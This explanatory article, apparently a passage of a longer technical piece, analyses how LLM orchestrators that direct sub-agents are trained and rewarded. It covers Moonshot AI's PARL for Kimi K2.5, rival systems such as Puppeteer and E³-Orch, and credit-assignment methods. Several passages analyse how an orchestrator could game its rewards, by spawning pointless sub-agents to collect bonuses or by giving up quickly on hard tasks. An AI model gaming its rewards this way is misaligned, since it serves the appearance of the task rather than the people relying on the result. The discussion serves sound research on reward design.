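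Parallel work can also fall short when the subtasks are not trivial at all. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) includes a run in which Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's coding product, had to rebuild a program that highlights log files. It started 17 sub-agents to investigate different behaviours of the program and assigned none of them to write it. The slow part of the job was no faster for having 17 helpers. If all 17 had completed their investigations, a plain finish rate would have given the run full marks. (This was a product test, with no reward involved, so it says nothing about how often the problem arose during PARL training.)

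### Why both weights fall to zero

Moonshot AI reduces λ1 and λ2 to zero, aiming for a final policy that optimises the task itself. In its January announcement, the company calls this staged reward shaping, which encourages parallel work early in training and gradually shifts the focus to success. The last column of the table shows the intended effect. Once the weights are zero, trivial subtasks earn nothing extra, and the orchestrator gains no reward from delegating unless it improves the result.

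The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the weights on the extra rewards fall before it has learned to delegate well, but lowering them too late gives it more time to learn how to collect those rewards. In the May 2026 survey, Zhang found no principled rule for the timing, and suggests basing it on a measurable sign that training has settled rather than on a count of training steps.

Annealing (the gradual reduction of the weights) also doesn't undo what the orchestrator has already learned. Once λ1 and λ2 are zero, a pointless sub-agent adds no reward, but it reduces the reward only if it worsens the answer or delays the run. All four strategies in the table then receive a reward of exactly 1, so the reward doesn't discourage padding. An orchestrator that learned to pad early in training could keep doing so. Whether it would be penalised depends on how the training counts steps.

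### Critical steps

An ordinary step limit would count every step by every agent, and dividing a search among ten sub-agents would then save nothing. Moonshot AI instead counts critical steps, the number of steps on the slowest path through the run. It divides the run into stages, one for each action by the orchestrator. If the action launches a group of sub-agents, the stage lasts until the slowest member is done. The total is

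CriticalSteps = Σ_t [ S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) ]

where S_main(t) is the number of orchestrator steps in stage t, usually 1, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by sub-agent i. The maximum picks out the longest-running sub-agent and is zero if the stage has none.

Suppose a search needs 300 steps. The orchestrator spends one step looking at the task, one launching ten sub-agents and one checking the result. If the sub-agents run in parallel and each takes 30 steps, the three stages take 1, 1 + 30 and 1 steps, for a total of 33. A lone agent would need 300, about nine times as many.

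If the orchestrator divides the work badly, most of that gain disappears. Suppose one sub-agent gets a job that takes 120 steps and the other nine take 20 each. The sub-agents still do 300 steps of searching, but the run now has 123 critical steps because the orchestrator waits another 100 steps for the last sub-agent after the other nine finish.

Adding 50 idle sub-agents to the even split leaves the total at 33 steps, because the longest sub-agent still takes 30. The total would stay at 33 even if each of the 50 spent 30 steps on useless searches.

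| Run | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 300 | 300 |
| Ten sub-agents, 30 steps each | 33 | 303 |
| Ten sub-agents, one with 120 steps and nine with 20 | 123 | 303 |
| Even split plus 50 idle sub-agents | 33 | 303 |
| Even split plus 50 sub-agents doing 30 useless steps each | 33 | 1,803 |

Moonshot AI says that extra subtasks bring "little benefit" under this measure unless they shorten the longest branch. This is true, but the measure doesn't penalize them either. The last run in the table does about six times as much work as the even split and gets the same count. The extra work is discouraged only indirectly, because 50 useless reports take up room in the orchestrator's context and may lead it to a worse answer.

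The lack of a penalty for total work matters because total work determines much of the cost. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), parallel sub-agents raised the cost of coding tasks severalfold but the final score only slightly. Counting critical steps would have missed most of that extra cost. Moonshot AI rewards saving tokens elsewhere in K2.5's training, but it doesn't say whether PARL used such a reward or whether the reward would have covered the sub-agents' tokens.

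Critical steps are also only a rough measure of time. Opening a large document and running a quick search may each count as one step. The formula assumes that all the sub-agents can run at once, but if the hardware can run only 20, the rest of a group of 60 must wait. This matters for the company's speed claims, because the Moonshot AI announcement gives the saving of 3 to 4.5 times in critical steps and translates it into elapsed time, whereas the technical report presents the same range directly as execution time.

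### Tasks that favour parallel work

Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator on artificial tasks that a lone agent would struggle to complete within the limits on steps and tool calls. Wide-search tasks require information from many independent sources, like the request for creators in 100 YouTube niches. Deep-search tasks require several lines of reasoning that the orchestrator combines later. The company also included jobs modelled on ordinary use, such as analysing long documents and downloading many files.

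Suppose the limit is 60 critical steps. A lone agent can't finish the 300-step search within that limit. The uneven split also fails because it needs 123 critical steps, while the even split succeeds with 33. With this limit and tasks this long, a reward for the correct answer alone favours a balanced division, even without r_parallel. This is probably why the orchestrator keeps delegating after λ1 has reached zero.

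A hard limit like this would not reward further savings, since runs of 33 and 59 critical steps would both pass. A penalty on each critical step would favor the run with fewer. Moonshot AI writes that it constrained training by critical steps, which sounds more like a limit than a penalty, but it doesn't give the rule.

According to Moonshot AI, the training prompts contain no explicit instruction to work in parallel. But in the configuration for testing K2.5, the description of the `assign_task` tool includes a suggestion that the orchestrator can "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible, to maximize performance." If the same description was present during training, the orchestrator had a written hint in every run. It would still have had to learn how many sub-agents to start and how to divide the work.

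The choice of tasks also limits what the orchestrator can learn about when not to delegate. Moonshot AI says that K2.5 learns from feedback whether to parallelise, without assuming that parallel work is always better. To learn this, it must train on enough tasks where delegation is a waste. The tasks Moonshot describes heavily favour delegation, and the company doesn't give the proportions. This is one reason to share the doubt in *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?* about whether PARL helps with arbitrary work or mainly with research that is easy to split.

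### From the reward to the update

The technical report also gives the update rule that was missing from the January announcement. For each task, the previous version of the policy, π_old, produces K rollouts. Training then looks for new weights θ that increase the average, over tasks, of

(1/N) Σ_j Σ_i [ Clip(ρ_ji, α, β) · (r_j − r̄) − τ · (log ρ_ji)² ]

where

- r_j is the reward of rollout j and r̄ is the mean reward of the K rollouts.
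- ρ_ji is the probability that the new policy gives to token i of rollout j, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it.
- N is the total number of tokens in the K rollouts.
- α, β and τ are settings that the developers choose.

In PARL, the tokens that count are the orchestrator's own.

The advantage is r_j − r̄, without the earlier formula's division by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 therefore give advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. As before, all the orchestrator's tokens in a rollout share one advantage.

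Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move. Suppose α is 0.8, β is 1.25, and a token had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy. If its probability under the new policy is 0.11, the ratio is 1.1 and the token contributes normally. If it is 0.20, the ratio is 2, which is outside the bounds, so the reward part of the formula no longer influences that token. The τ term separately penalises large changes in either direction.

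The best-known form of clipping, from a method called Proximal Policy Optimization, depends on the sign of the advantage. If the token at 0.20 belonged to a bad rollout, that method would still let the update push its probability back down. Moonshot AI's version ignores the token whether the rollout was good or bad. (The text of the report places the bounds on the logarithm of the ratio, while its formula places them on the ratio itself. The example follows the formula, since both bounds are positive and an unchanged token has a logarithm of zero.)

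Moonshot AI introduced this clipping because the software that produces rollouts and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In long runs with many tool calls, these differences can distort the model's updates. The company reports that clipping was essential for stable training on such tasks. Freezing the sub-agents removes one source of instability, but the orchestrator's training still needs safeguards against others.

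### Small sub-agents first

PARL needs many agent runs. If the orchestrator starts 100 sub-agents in each of eight rollouts, comparing those rollouts on a single task requires 800 sub-agent runs and eight orchestrator runs. Moonshot AI's training software can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, enough for about 124 such comparisons. It can also shift computing capacity between the orchestrator and the sub-agents as the balance of work changes.

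To save computing power, Moonshot AI first trains the orchestrator with small sub-agents and later switches to larger, more capable ones. Both sets are frozen, meaning that training never updates their weights. The orchestrator may have learned to cut tasks into very small pieces because the small models could not manage more. If so, it needs enough training with the larger models to drop that habit. Moonshot AI doesn't report how the orchestrator's behaviour changed at the switch.

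### What Moonshot AI has not disclosed

*The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists K2.5's training data and training methods as undisclosed in *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*. For the methods this goes too far, since the reward formula and the update rule are public. But several gaps would prevent anyone from reproducing PARL:

- **The extra rewards.** Moonshot AI doesn't say whether r_parallel depends on the number of sub-agents or only on whether there are any. It also doesn't say who or what decides that a subtask is complete.
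- **The annealing schedule.** The starting values of λ1 and λ2 are missing, as are the points at which they begin to fall and reach zero.
- **The step constraint.** The size of the limit on critical steps is unknown, and so is whether exceeding it ends the run or reduces the reward.
- **The sub-agents.** The report doesn't identify the checkpoints, the sizes of the smaller models or the time of the switch.
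- **The tasks and settings.** The number and mix of training tasks are missing, along with K, α, β, τ and the amount of computing power.

Secondary accounts sometimes fill these gaps with details Moonshot AI has not published. Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for real speed-up over a serial run, but the technical report calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for starting sub-agents. The survey also classes PARL as training with frozen sub-agents followed by joint training, but the report describes no joint phase. In the report, only the orchestrator is updated, and the later change it mentions is the move to larger sub-agents.

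Moonshot AI publishes a chart showing accuracy on the training tasks and the amount of parallel work rising together, but the chart doesn't mark when λ1 reached zero. A rise that continued after that point would suggest that the orchestrator had learned to delegate because it helped, while r_parallel alone could explain a rise that had stopped by then. The company also publishes no comparison runs without r_finish, the critical-step constraint or the freezing of the sub-agents, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

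## Other ways to train and reward an orchestrator

PARL constrains only the steps on the slowest path through a run, so an orchestrator can waste a lot of parallel work and lose little reward. Several other methods also train only the orchestrator, and most of them penalize all the work the team does. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian et al., 2025) subtracts a penalty for computation from the reward of its orchestrator, Puppeteer. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* rewards ParaManager with the sum of its scores for correctness, format, variety and economy. Ruan and colleagues trained AOrchestra's orchestrator by imitation. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) scores individual decisions instead of whole runs.

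| System | Orchestrator model | Learning signal | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer | 70-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3.1 | Correctness minus computing cost | Agents built on six small or eight large models, in runs of up to four steps |
| AOrchestra | Qwen3-8B | Recorded decisions of a stronger orchestrator | One new sub-agent per delegation, up to ten attempts |
| ParaManager | Qwen3-4B | Correctness, format, variety and economy | Three models of 20 to 30 billion parameters, up to four calls at once |
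| E³-Orch | Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness, cost and valid plans, scored per decision | Two kinds of sub-agent, working in parallel where the plan allows |

These teams are far smaller than a K2.5 swarm, so their results are weak evidence about directing a hundred sub-agents.

### What the cost weight decides

The simplest way to charge for work is to subtract it from the reward, as Liu and Xiong do when they train an orchestrator to stop:

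reward = success − λ × cost

Here success is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an orchestrator can choose between two plans for a task. Plan A uses a large team, succeeds 80% of the time and costs 10 units. Plan B uses a small team, succeeds 70% of the time and costs 3. Their average rewards are 0.8 − 10λ and 0.7 − 3λ, which are equal when λ = 0.1/7, or about 0.014.

| λ | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
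|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.67 | A |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 | B |

Setting λ means deciding how many units a right answer is worth. Over 100 tasks, plan A uses 700 more units than plan B and gets ten more right answers, so each extra right answer takes 70 units. If a right answer is worth more than that, λ should be below 0.014. Training switches abruptly from favouring plan A to favouring plan B as λ rises from 0.013 to 0.016.

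One λ may not suit every user. Someone checking a legal filing would probably choose plan A, while someone settling a bet would not. Training puts the preference in the orchestrator's weights, so users can't adjust it unless the developers also trained the model to follow stated preferences.

When every attempt fails, the rewards differ only by the cost term. Suppose λ is 0.01 and four rollouts of a hard task all give wrong answers, three at a cost of 10 and one at a cost of 3. Their rewards are −0.10, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.03. The group-relative formula, which divides by the standard deviation, gives the lowest-cost failure an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A lone success among three equal-cost failures would get the same +1.73. Making λ smaller doesn't help, because the division cancels it out. On tasks that are too hard, an orchestrator could therefore learn to give up quickly,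 which is another route to serial collapse. Moonshot AI's update rule omits the division and would give the lowest-cost failure only about +0.05.

### Puppeteer: a charge for every step

At each step, Puppeteer's orchestrator chooses which agent acts next. An agent is a combination of a model, a way of reasoning (such as critique or summarising) and a set of tools. One of the choices ends the run. The final reward is the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, minus λ times the cost of each step, with λ = 0.1. The cost of step t is

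C_t = F × log(1 + t/φ)

where φ is the maximum number of steps and F depends on how much computing the step uses. Later steps therefore cost more than earlier ones. If F were 1 and φ were 4, a one-step run would lose about 0.02 and a four-step run about 0.19. The three extra steps would have to raise the chance of a right answer by about 17 percentage points to be worth taking.

Puppeteer scales each update by the rollout's reward, without first comparing rollouts in a group. A failed rollout that used little compute gets a reward slightly below zero, so it doesn't receive the large boost described above.

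With large models in the team, training raised the average score across four benchmarks from 0.69 to 0.77. The best competing system tested, an automatically designed workflow for a single agent, scored 0.69. When all the agents used the same small model, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.61. With a mixed team of small models, it barely moved, from 0.627 to 0.632, and two of the four benchmark scores fell. Dang and colleagues describe the trend with small models as similar to that with large ones, which is fair for the single-model team but not for the mixed team.

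Token use fell in almost every setting. With large models, the orchestrator learned to stop earlier, while with small ones it kept about the same number of steps but chose agents that used fewer tokens. Ending the run is one of Puppeteer's actions, and training weighs it against the computation needed to continue. Zhang's survey includes Puppeteer, so its finding that none of the surveyed systems explicitly trained the stopping decision looks too strong.

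### AOrchestra: success against dollars

Ruan and colleagues state AOrchestra's objective as success minus λ times cost, but they did not use reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator on it. They improved the orchestrator in two other ways and measured the results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

The imitation training used 2,000 recorded runs with Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce its decisions. Accuracy rose from 56.97% to 68.48%, or from 94 to 113 of the 165 questions. The average cost per question also rose, from $0.36 to $0.68, and the trained orchestrator made 56% more attempts. The training did not penalise cost, since its only signal was the recorded decisions. The trained orchestrator also remained well behind Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 80% as the orchestrator without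 extra training.

The other method changes the orchestrator's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. In each of five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read six runs with their scores and costs, then edited the prompt. When the orchestrator could choose among several models for its sub-agents, accuracy rose from 72.12% to 75.15% and cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The accuracy gain amounts to five questions, so it may be partly luck.

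These costs are in dollars, so they show what λ would mean in practice. All four configurations below use Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator.

| Sub-agents | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.00% | $0.79 |
| Mixed models, edited prompt | 75.15% | $0.57 |
| Mixed models, original prompt | 72.12% | $0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.87% | $0.14 |

Going from DeepSeek to Gemini sub-agents adds about 12 percentage points for $0.65, or roughly $5.36 for each extra right answer. If a right answer is worth more than that, the Gemini team is the best of the four. If it is worth less, the DeepSeek team is. No value of λ makes the edited prompt the best choice, even though none of the other three beats it on both accuracy and cost. (The margin is small: two more right answers would have given it a narrow range of λ.)

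A fixed λ can therefore miss a sensible compromise. Someone with $0.60 to spend per question would do better to maximize accuracy within that limit, which selects the edited prompt.

### ParaManager: four scores added together

ParaManager's orchestrator is the smallest of the four, and it can call several models and tools at once. Its reward is

R = R_task + R_fmt + R_div + R_eff

where each term lies between 0 and 1. R_task is 1 for a right answer, and R_fmt is the share of rounds in which the orchestrator's output has the required format. Half of R_div depends on making at least 1.25 calls per round on average, and the other half on using at least three different tools. Because these are thresholds, starting more calls than that earns nothing extra. Unlike PARL's reward for starting sub-agents, though, this one does not fade to zero in the published formula.

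R_eff is the average of a length score and a tool-cost score. The tool-cost score is 1 up to a target of 8 units, then falls linearly to 0 at 16. The formula has no λ, but it still penalizes tool use above the target. Each unit between 8 and 16 reduces the total reward by 1/16, or 0.0625, while units below 8 don't reduce it. If plans A and B were measured in these units, A would lose 0.125 for its two units over the target and B would lose nothing, so B would score higher, with 0.700 to A's 0.675.

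Because the weights are equal, a wrong answer can earn the same reward as a right one. A wrong answer with perfect format, enough variety and low cost scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A right answer that uses more than twice each of the two budgets can also score 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3.

Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from 4,470 successful runs, including some in which the orchestrator recovered from a failed tool call. Without this step, its early calls often failed to run, and it went back to answering directly in a single turn. This resembles the serial collapse that Moonshot AI wanted to prevent, but here the orchestrator first had to learn to write calls that worked.

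ParaManager averaged 70.5% across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding, up from 63.4% after imitation alone. The best single model averaged 66.9% with a vote over eight answers to each question, and a version of ParaManager limited to one call at a time averaged 66.5%. On the mathematics tests, parallel calls cut the time per question from 660 to 529 seconds but used 18% more tokens than serial calls.

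The comparison with other trained orchestrators is less reliable, because Puppeteer and ToolOrchestra ran on their released weights with ParaManager's tools, which ParaManager had trained on. After training, ParaManager sent almost exactly a third of its calls to each of the three models. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* interprets this as a sign that ParaManager uses the models' different strengths, but an orchestrator that chose at random would produce the same split.

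*ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a small orchestrator on correctness, cost, delay and the user's preferences about cost and tools, so the trade-off can vary between users. According to its developers, the orchestrator outperformed an agent that used GPT-5 for every step on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, while calling GPT-5 in only about 40% of its own steps.

### E³-Orch: trying a decision again

When two complete rollouts get different rewards, any of their decisions could have caused the difference. E³-Orch therefore returns to one decision, tries alternatives from that point and compares the results.

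One GAIA question is about a man whose portrait is in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It asks which one of the clergymen who consecrated him as a bishop never became pope. The trained orchestrator set three milestones: identify the man, find out who consecrated him, and check which of those clergymen became pope. It wrote a plan for each milestone, listing the subtasks, their dependencies and the sub-agent for each subtask.

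The software runs a plan by starting every subtask whose inputs are ready, passing on the results and repeating. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses the same rule for tool calls, and fills in the details of a call only when the call is ready to run. The plan can therefore set the order of work before the orchestrator knows, for example, whose consecration record it needs to find.

If training branches at the plan for the second milestone, every branch starts with the subject already identified as Cardinal Fernando Niño de Guevara. One branch might look up his consecration once and check that the record is for the right man, while another might search two sources for the same names. Each branch then continues to a final answer. Training can also branch at the milestone itself, where the orchestrator chooses a new goal as well as a new plan. With the published settings, each task starts with two full runs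 and adds as many as 16 branches. Each starting run and its branches form a tree of rollouts.

Because later steps involve chance, one success does not prove that a decision was good. If n branches follow from a decision and k of them succeed, its performance reward is

R_perf = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. The result is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of an imaginary decision that failed in all n attempts, if every success rate was equally likely beforehand.

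| Successes | Success rate | R_perf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.778 |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.833 |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.917 |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.976 |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.985 |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.996 |

The formula sensibly gives a single success less credit than two successes in four attempts. However, it compares each decision with one that never works, so it barely separates a decision that works half the time from one that always works. It can even score a less reliable decision higher, as when 4 successes in 8 attempts beat 3 in 4. Even so, when Liu and colleagues replaced the formula with the plain success rate, average performance fell by 1.7 to 3.3 points, depending on the type of task.

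The cost reward compares a decision with its siblings, the alternatives tried from the same point. If three siblings use 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, their scores are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Using 7,900, 8,000 and 8,100 tokens would give the same scores, because the formula divides by the spread. A third reward, for completeness, is 1 if the decision is well formed and can run, and 0 otherwise. Training normalises each reward separately and adds them with weights of 1 for performance, 0.1 for cost and 0.1 for completeness. Because of the normalisation, whoever sets the cost weight can't work out from it how many tokens a right answer is worth.

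Liu and colleagues compared E³-Orch with eleven other systems on seven benchmarks, giving every competing orchestrator the same underlying model and training settings. E³-Orch came first on all seven, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. On GAIA with small sub-agents, for example, it scored 20.5% against 17.2% for the runner-up.

Removing one part at a time shows where the gains came from:

| Version | Mathematics | Tokens per maths task | Deep research |
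|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3% | 6,200 | 14.2% |
| Independent rollouts instead of trees | 48.8% | 7,800 | 10.0% |
| No cost reward | 50.6% | 11,300 | 13.5% |
| No milestones | 46.3% | 8,500 | 10.3% |

Tree-structured rollouts clearly helped, but on mathematics the milestones helped more, so part of the advantage comes from how the system organises work rather than from the reward. Penalising resource use nearly halved the tokens on mathematics without lowering accuracy. Without the completeness reward, only 60% of plans could run, compared with 95% for the full method.

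The main weakness is the narrow choice of sub-agents during training. Both kinds of sub-agent used the same 7-billion-parameter model, one with a context limit of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096 at twice the price. The orchestrator learned when a longer context was worth paying for, which is easier than judging the strengths of different models. It still kept its lead when Liu and colleagues switched the sub-agents to GPT-5-mini or added a larger model as a third choice.

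It is also unclear whether E³-Orch's parallel calls result from its training or its prompt. It ran 17% to 40% of its sub-agent calls in parallel, while the competing systems ran none. But its planning prompt includes the instruction "Prefer parallelism", and Liu and colleagues give no figure for the orchestrator before training.

### Models that fork their own reasoning

A model can also divide up its own reasoning. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), the model can write a `spawn` command with a list of messages, each of which starts another thread of the same model. Each thread sees only its own message. The threads run in parallel and return their results through a `join`, and then the parent continues writing. A thread whose search fails returns no solution path, so it adds little to the parent's context.

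*ThreadWeaver* (2025) treats `spawn` and `join` as actions of a single policy, alongside writing ordinary text. A model could use them to work through separate cases of a proof or try two solutions at once.

Here the parent and its children share weights. An update that changes how the model splits a problem also changes how its children solve their parts, so training can't hold the children fixed as PARL does. A wrong answer may come from how the parent split the problem or from a child's reasoning.

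## Why a shared reward says little about each agent

When several agents learn from one result, as the parent and children of a forking model do, the simplest scheme is a shared reward, which gives every agent the team's score unchanged. Averaged over enough rollouts, the updates move each agent in a direction that improves the team. But the updates are noisy, because "each agent's update carries every other agent's luck", as Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) write in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*.

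### How the noise grows with the team

Let the team score be the sum of the contributions of N agents:

R = X_1 + X_2 + … + X_N

Assume that the contributions are independent and have the same variance σ². The score then has variance Nσ². The covariance between agent i's contribution and the score is σ², because the other terms are independent of it. The correlation is therefore

σ² / (σ × σ√N) = 1/√N

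For 100 agents the correlation is 0.1. Its square, 1%, is the share of the variation in the score that comes from this agent.

Suppose 100 sub-agents each look up one fact and are right half the time. The team score is the number of right answers, with a standard deviation of 5. One sub-agent starts opening original sources instead of trusting search snippets, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 70% and the average team score by 0.2. Measuring that gain from the team score alone, with a standard error of 0.1, takes about 5,000 rollouts with the new habit and 5,000 without it. If this sub-agent is scored separately, about 50 of each are enough. The team score requires 100 times as many rollouts because it includes the variation from all 100 sub-agents.

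In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng proved in 2005 that any algorithm that learns only from the team score needs, in the worst case, a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of agents. If each agent has its own score and directly affects only a few others, the number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the team size. They suggest that 100,000 traffic lights learning from a team score might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. With its constants and logarithm included, their formula shows only that at least about 2,800 days are needed in the worst case, so the growth rate is more informative than the example.

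Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the noise in the standard update in a simple game where agents share a penalty for overloading resources. Its variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. That is about a 640-fold increase for a team 300 times larger, somewhat faster than the simple rule predicts.

The same arithmetic applies when a single agent makes many similar decisions in one rollout. *Critical-State RL* (2026) derives that when K independent decisions share one reward, the signal-to-noise ratio falls as 1/√K and the amount of data needed grows as K. If an orchestrator hands out 100 assignments, a single reward therefore gives little information about which ones were good, even when the sub-agents are frozen.

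### When agents depend on one another

The contributions of agents in a swarm are rarely independent. If every pair of contributions has correlation ρ, the correlation between one agent's contribution and the team score is √((1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N). With 100 agents and ρ = 0.2, that is 0.46, compared with 0.1 for independent contributions. Much of the higher correlation comes from shared causes rather than the agent's own work. For example, an ambiguous instruction may mislead forty sub-agents at once, and a sub-agent that did careful work in that run gets the same low reward as the rest.

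Contributions are also unequal. Zhang gives the example of one critical message that turns a 1,500-step run from failure into success. If one agent in a team of 100 contributes 100 times as much variance as each of the others, its correlation with the score is 0.71, and the correlation for each of the others falls to 0.07.

In *s³* (2026), a method for training swarms, the team's reward depends on whether at least one agent reaches the right answer, not on the sum of the agents' scores. A successful team loses up to a quarter of its reward for the tokens it used. Summing the scores would give larger teams more reward just for their size, while averaging them would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus.

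Rewarding a team for its best agent's result can make it much harder to tell how much each agent contributed. If each of 100 agents has an independent 5% chance of success, the team succeeds 99.4% of the time. One agent's success changes the team's result only when the other 99 fail, which happens in about 0.6% of runs. The correlation between its success and the team's is about 0.018, which takes roughly 32 times as much data to detect as a correlation of 0.1.

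Team size matters less when training compares alternatives from the same point in a run. In *The Trace Is the State* (2026), with teams of 2 to 10 language-model agents, the noise in an estimated advantage has variance

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

where n is the number of alternatives tried, B is the number of rollouts divided among them, and σ² is now the variance of the final score after a given alternative. The measured noise matched this formula to within 9%. N doesn't appear in it, because luck before the decision is the same for every alternative. A larger team can still raise σ² if more agents act after the decision.

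### Rewards for idle agents

Under a shared reward, successful rollouts make an idle sub-agent's empty reports more likely, and failed ones make them less likely. If the reports don't affect the result, these updates cancel out on average, so they don't consistently favor working over staying idle. If the sub-agent's work would help a little, the updates favor working on average, but noise from the other agents can hide this for thousands of rollouts. Ben-Gal and Tong trace the general problem to economists' work on human teams in the 1970s and 1980s.

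Rewarding only the agent whose output the team uses doesn't measure each agent's contribution either. Ben-Gal and Tong consider a router that picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's the rest. When both answers are right, agent 1 receives an average reward of 0.8, although the team would do just as well without it. If the router judges the answers, each agent can raise its own reward by getting picked more often, even if the team's results don't improve.

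### Teammates that keep changing

An agent that learns independently treats the other agents as part of its environment and doesn't observe their actions, as *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) explains. When the other agents are learning too, that environment changes each time they update.

Imagine two sub-agents that must search two archives, X and Y. The team succeeds only if they choose different ones, and each starts by choosing X 60% of the time. Y is the better choice for either of them, because the other is probably at X. If both update in small steps, both shift towards Y until each is choosing at random. The team then succeeds half the time, and neither agent has a reason to prefer one archive. (Random differences between their updates would eventually pull them apart.)

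If only one of the two agents updates, it learns to choose Y every time. The other can then learn to choose X, and the team always succeeds. HAPPO, an older multi-agent method that Yang and Liu discuss, updates agents one at a time for this reason, but each agent has to wait for the ones before it to finish updating. PARL avoids the problem by freezing the sub-agents.

### The run that never happened

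Since a trace doesn't show how the orchestrator would have done alone, one might compare its average success with and without sub-agents. This can give the wrong answer, because the orchestrator may delegate more often on hard tasks. In this invented example, delegation helps on both kinds of task:

| | Works alone | Starts sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 81 of 90 succeed (90%) | 10 of 10 succeed (100%) |
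| Hard tasks | 2 of 10 succeed (20%) | 36 of 90 succeed (40%) |
| All tasks | 83 of 100 succeed (83%) | 46 of 100 succeed (46%) |

The bottom row makes delegation look harmful only because most of the delegated tasks were hard.

Comparing rollouts of the same prompt removes this error for a decision at the start of a run. It helps less later, when one rollout may already have found the key document and another may not have.

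*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a later survey of credit assignment, says that comparing two branches measures the effect of a decision only if both start from the same restored state and continue under the same policy and scoring rules. The restored state must include any hidden conditions that affect the result. Feeding the old transcript back to the model may not be enough, because a web page or a file may have changed in the meantime.

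Logs alone can leave it unclear whether a decision helped or hurt. An orchestrator might start a checker in half its runs, depending on a condition missing from the log, and succeed every time. One possible explanation is that the runs with a checker would have failed without it, and the others would have succeeded either way. Another is that a checker would have introduced errors that made the unchecked runs fail, while the checked runs would have succeeded without it. Both fit the log, but starting a checker raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points under the first explanation and lowers it by 50 under the second.

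Assigning credit for a choice not to delegate is especially hard, because that choice leaves no branch in the trace. In the May 2026 survey, Zhang found no method that addressed this problem.

### Difference rewards and Shapley values

One way to measure an agent's contribution is to ask what the team would have scored without it. Let v(S) be the score of a group S, and let T be the whole team. Agent i's difference reward is

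D_i = v(T) − v(T without i)

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, also takes into account what an agent contributes to smaller groups. To compute it, you add the agents one at a time, record how much the score rises when agent i joins, and average this over all possible orders.

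Consider a task that needs agent A and at least one of B and C. A might find a document that either B or C can translate. All three do their jobs, and the team scores 1. There are six orders of joining:

| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival brings success |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A makes the difference in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. The three kinds of reward are therefore:

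| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The shared reward encourages B and C as strongly as it encourages A, and would encourage an idle fourth agent just as much. The difference reward and the Shapley value would give that agent 0.

With a difference reward of 0, B gets the same reward whether it translates or stops. If training also penalizes token use, B gets a higher reward by stopping, and so does C. If B stops first, C's difference reward rises to 1, so C keeps working and the team avoids a duplicate translation, but if both stop in the same update, the team fails.

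The Shapley value gives B and C 1/6 each because either can replace the other. This helps preserve a backup, which is useful if translations sometimes fail and wasteful if they don't. The Shapley value can also give too little credit for essential work. If C fails, the team needs both A and B, and each gets 1/2, although B's work now decides whether the team succeeds. The difference reward would give B the full 1.

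Shapley values always add up to the team's score, but difference rewards need not. When C fails, A and B each have a difference reward of 1, which adds up to 2. Shapley values still can't give the right total for every smaller group. A, B and C are each worth 0 alone, but A and B together are worth 1, so no fixed number for each agent can give the right total for every group. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no such set of numbers exists whenever agents interact.

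For training, they also distinguish between removing absent agents and replacing them with their average behaviour. If absent agents are replaced, updates based on Shapley values still point, on average, in the direction that improves the team. If absent agents are removed, they guarantee this only for updates based on the difference reward.

### Why a hundred agents force sampling

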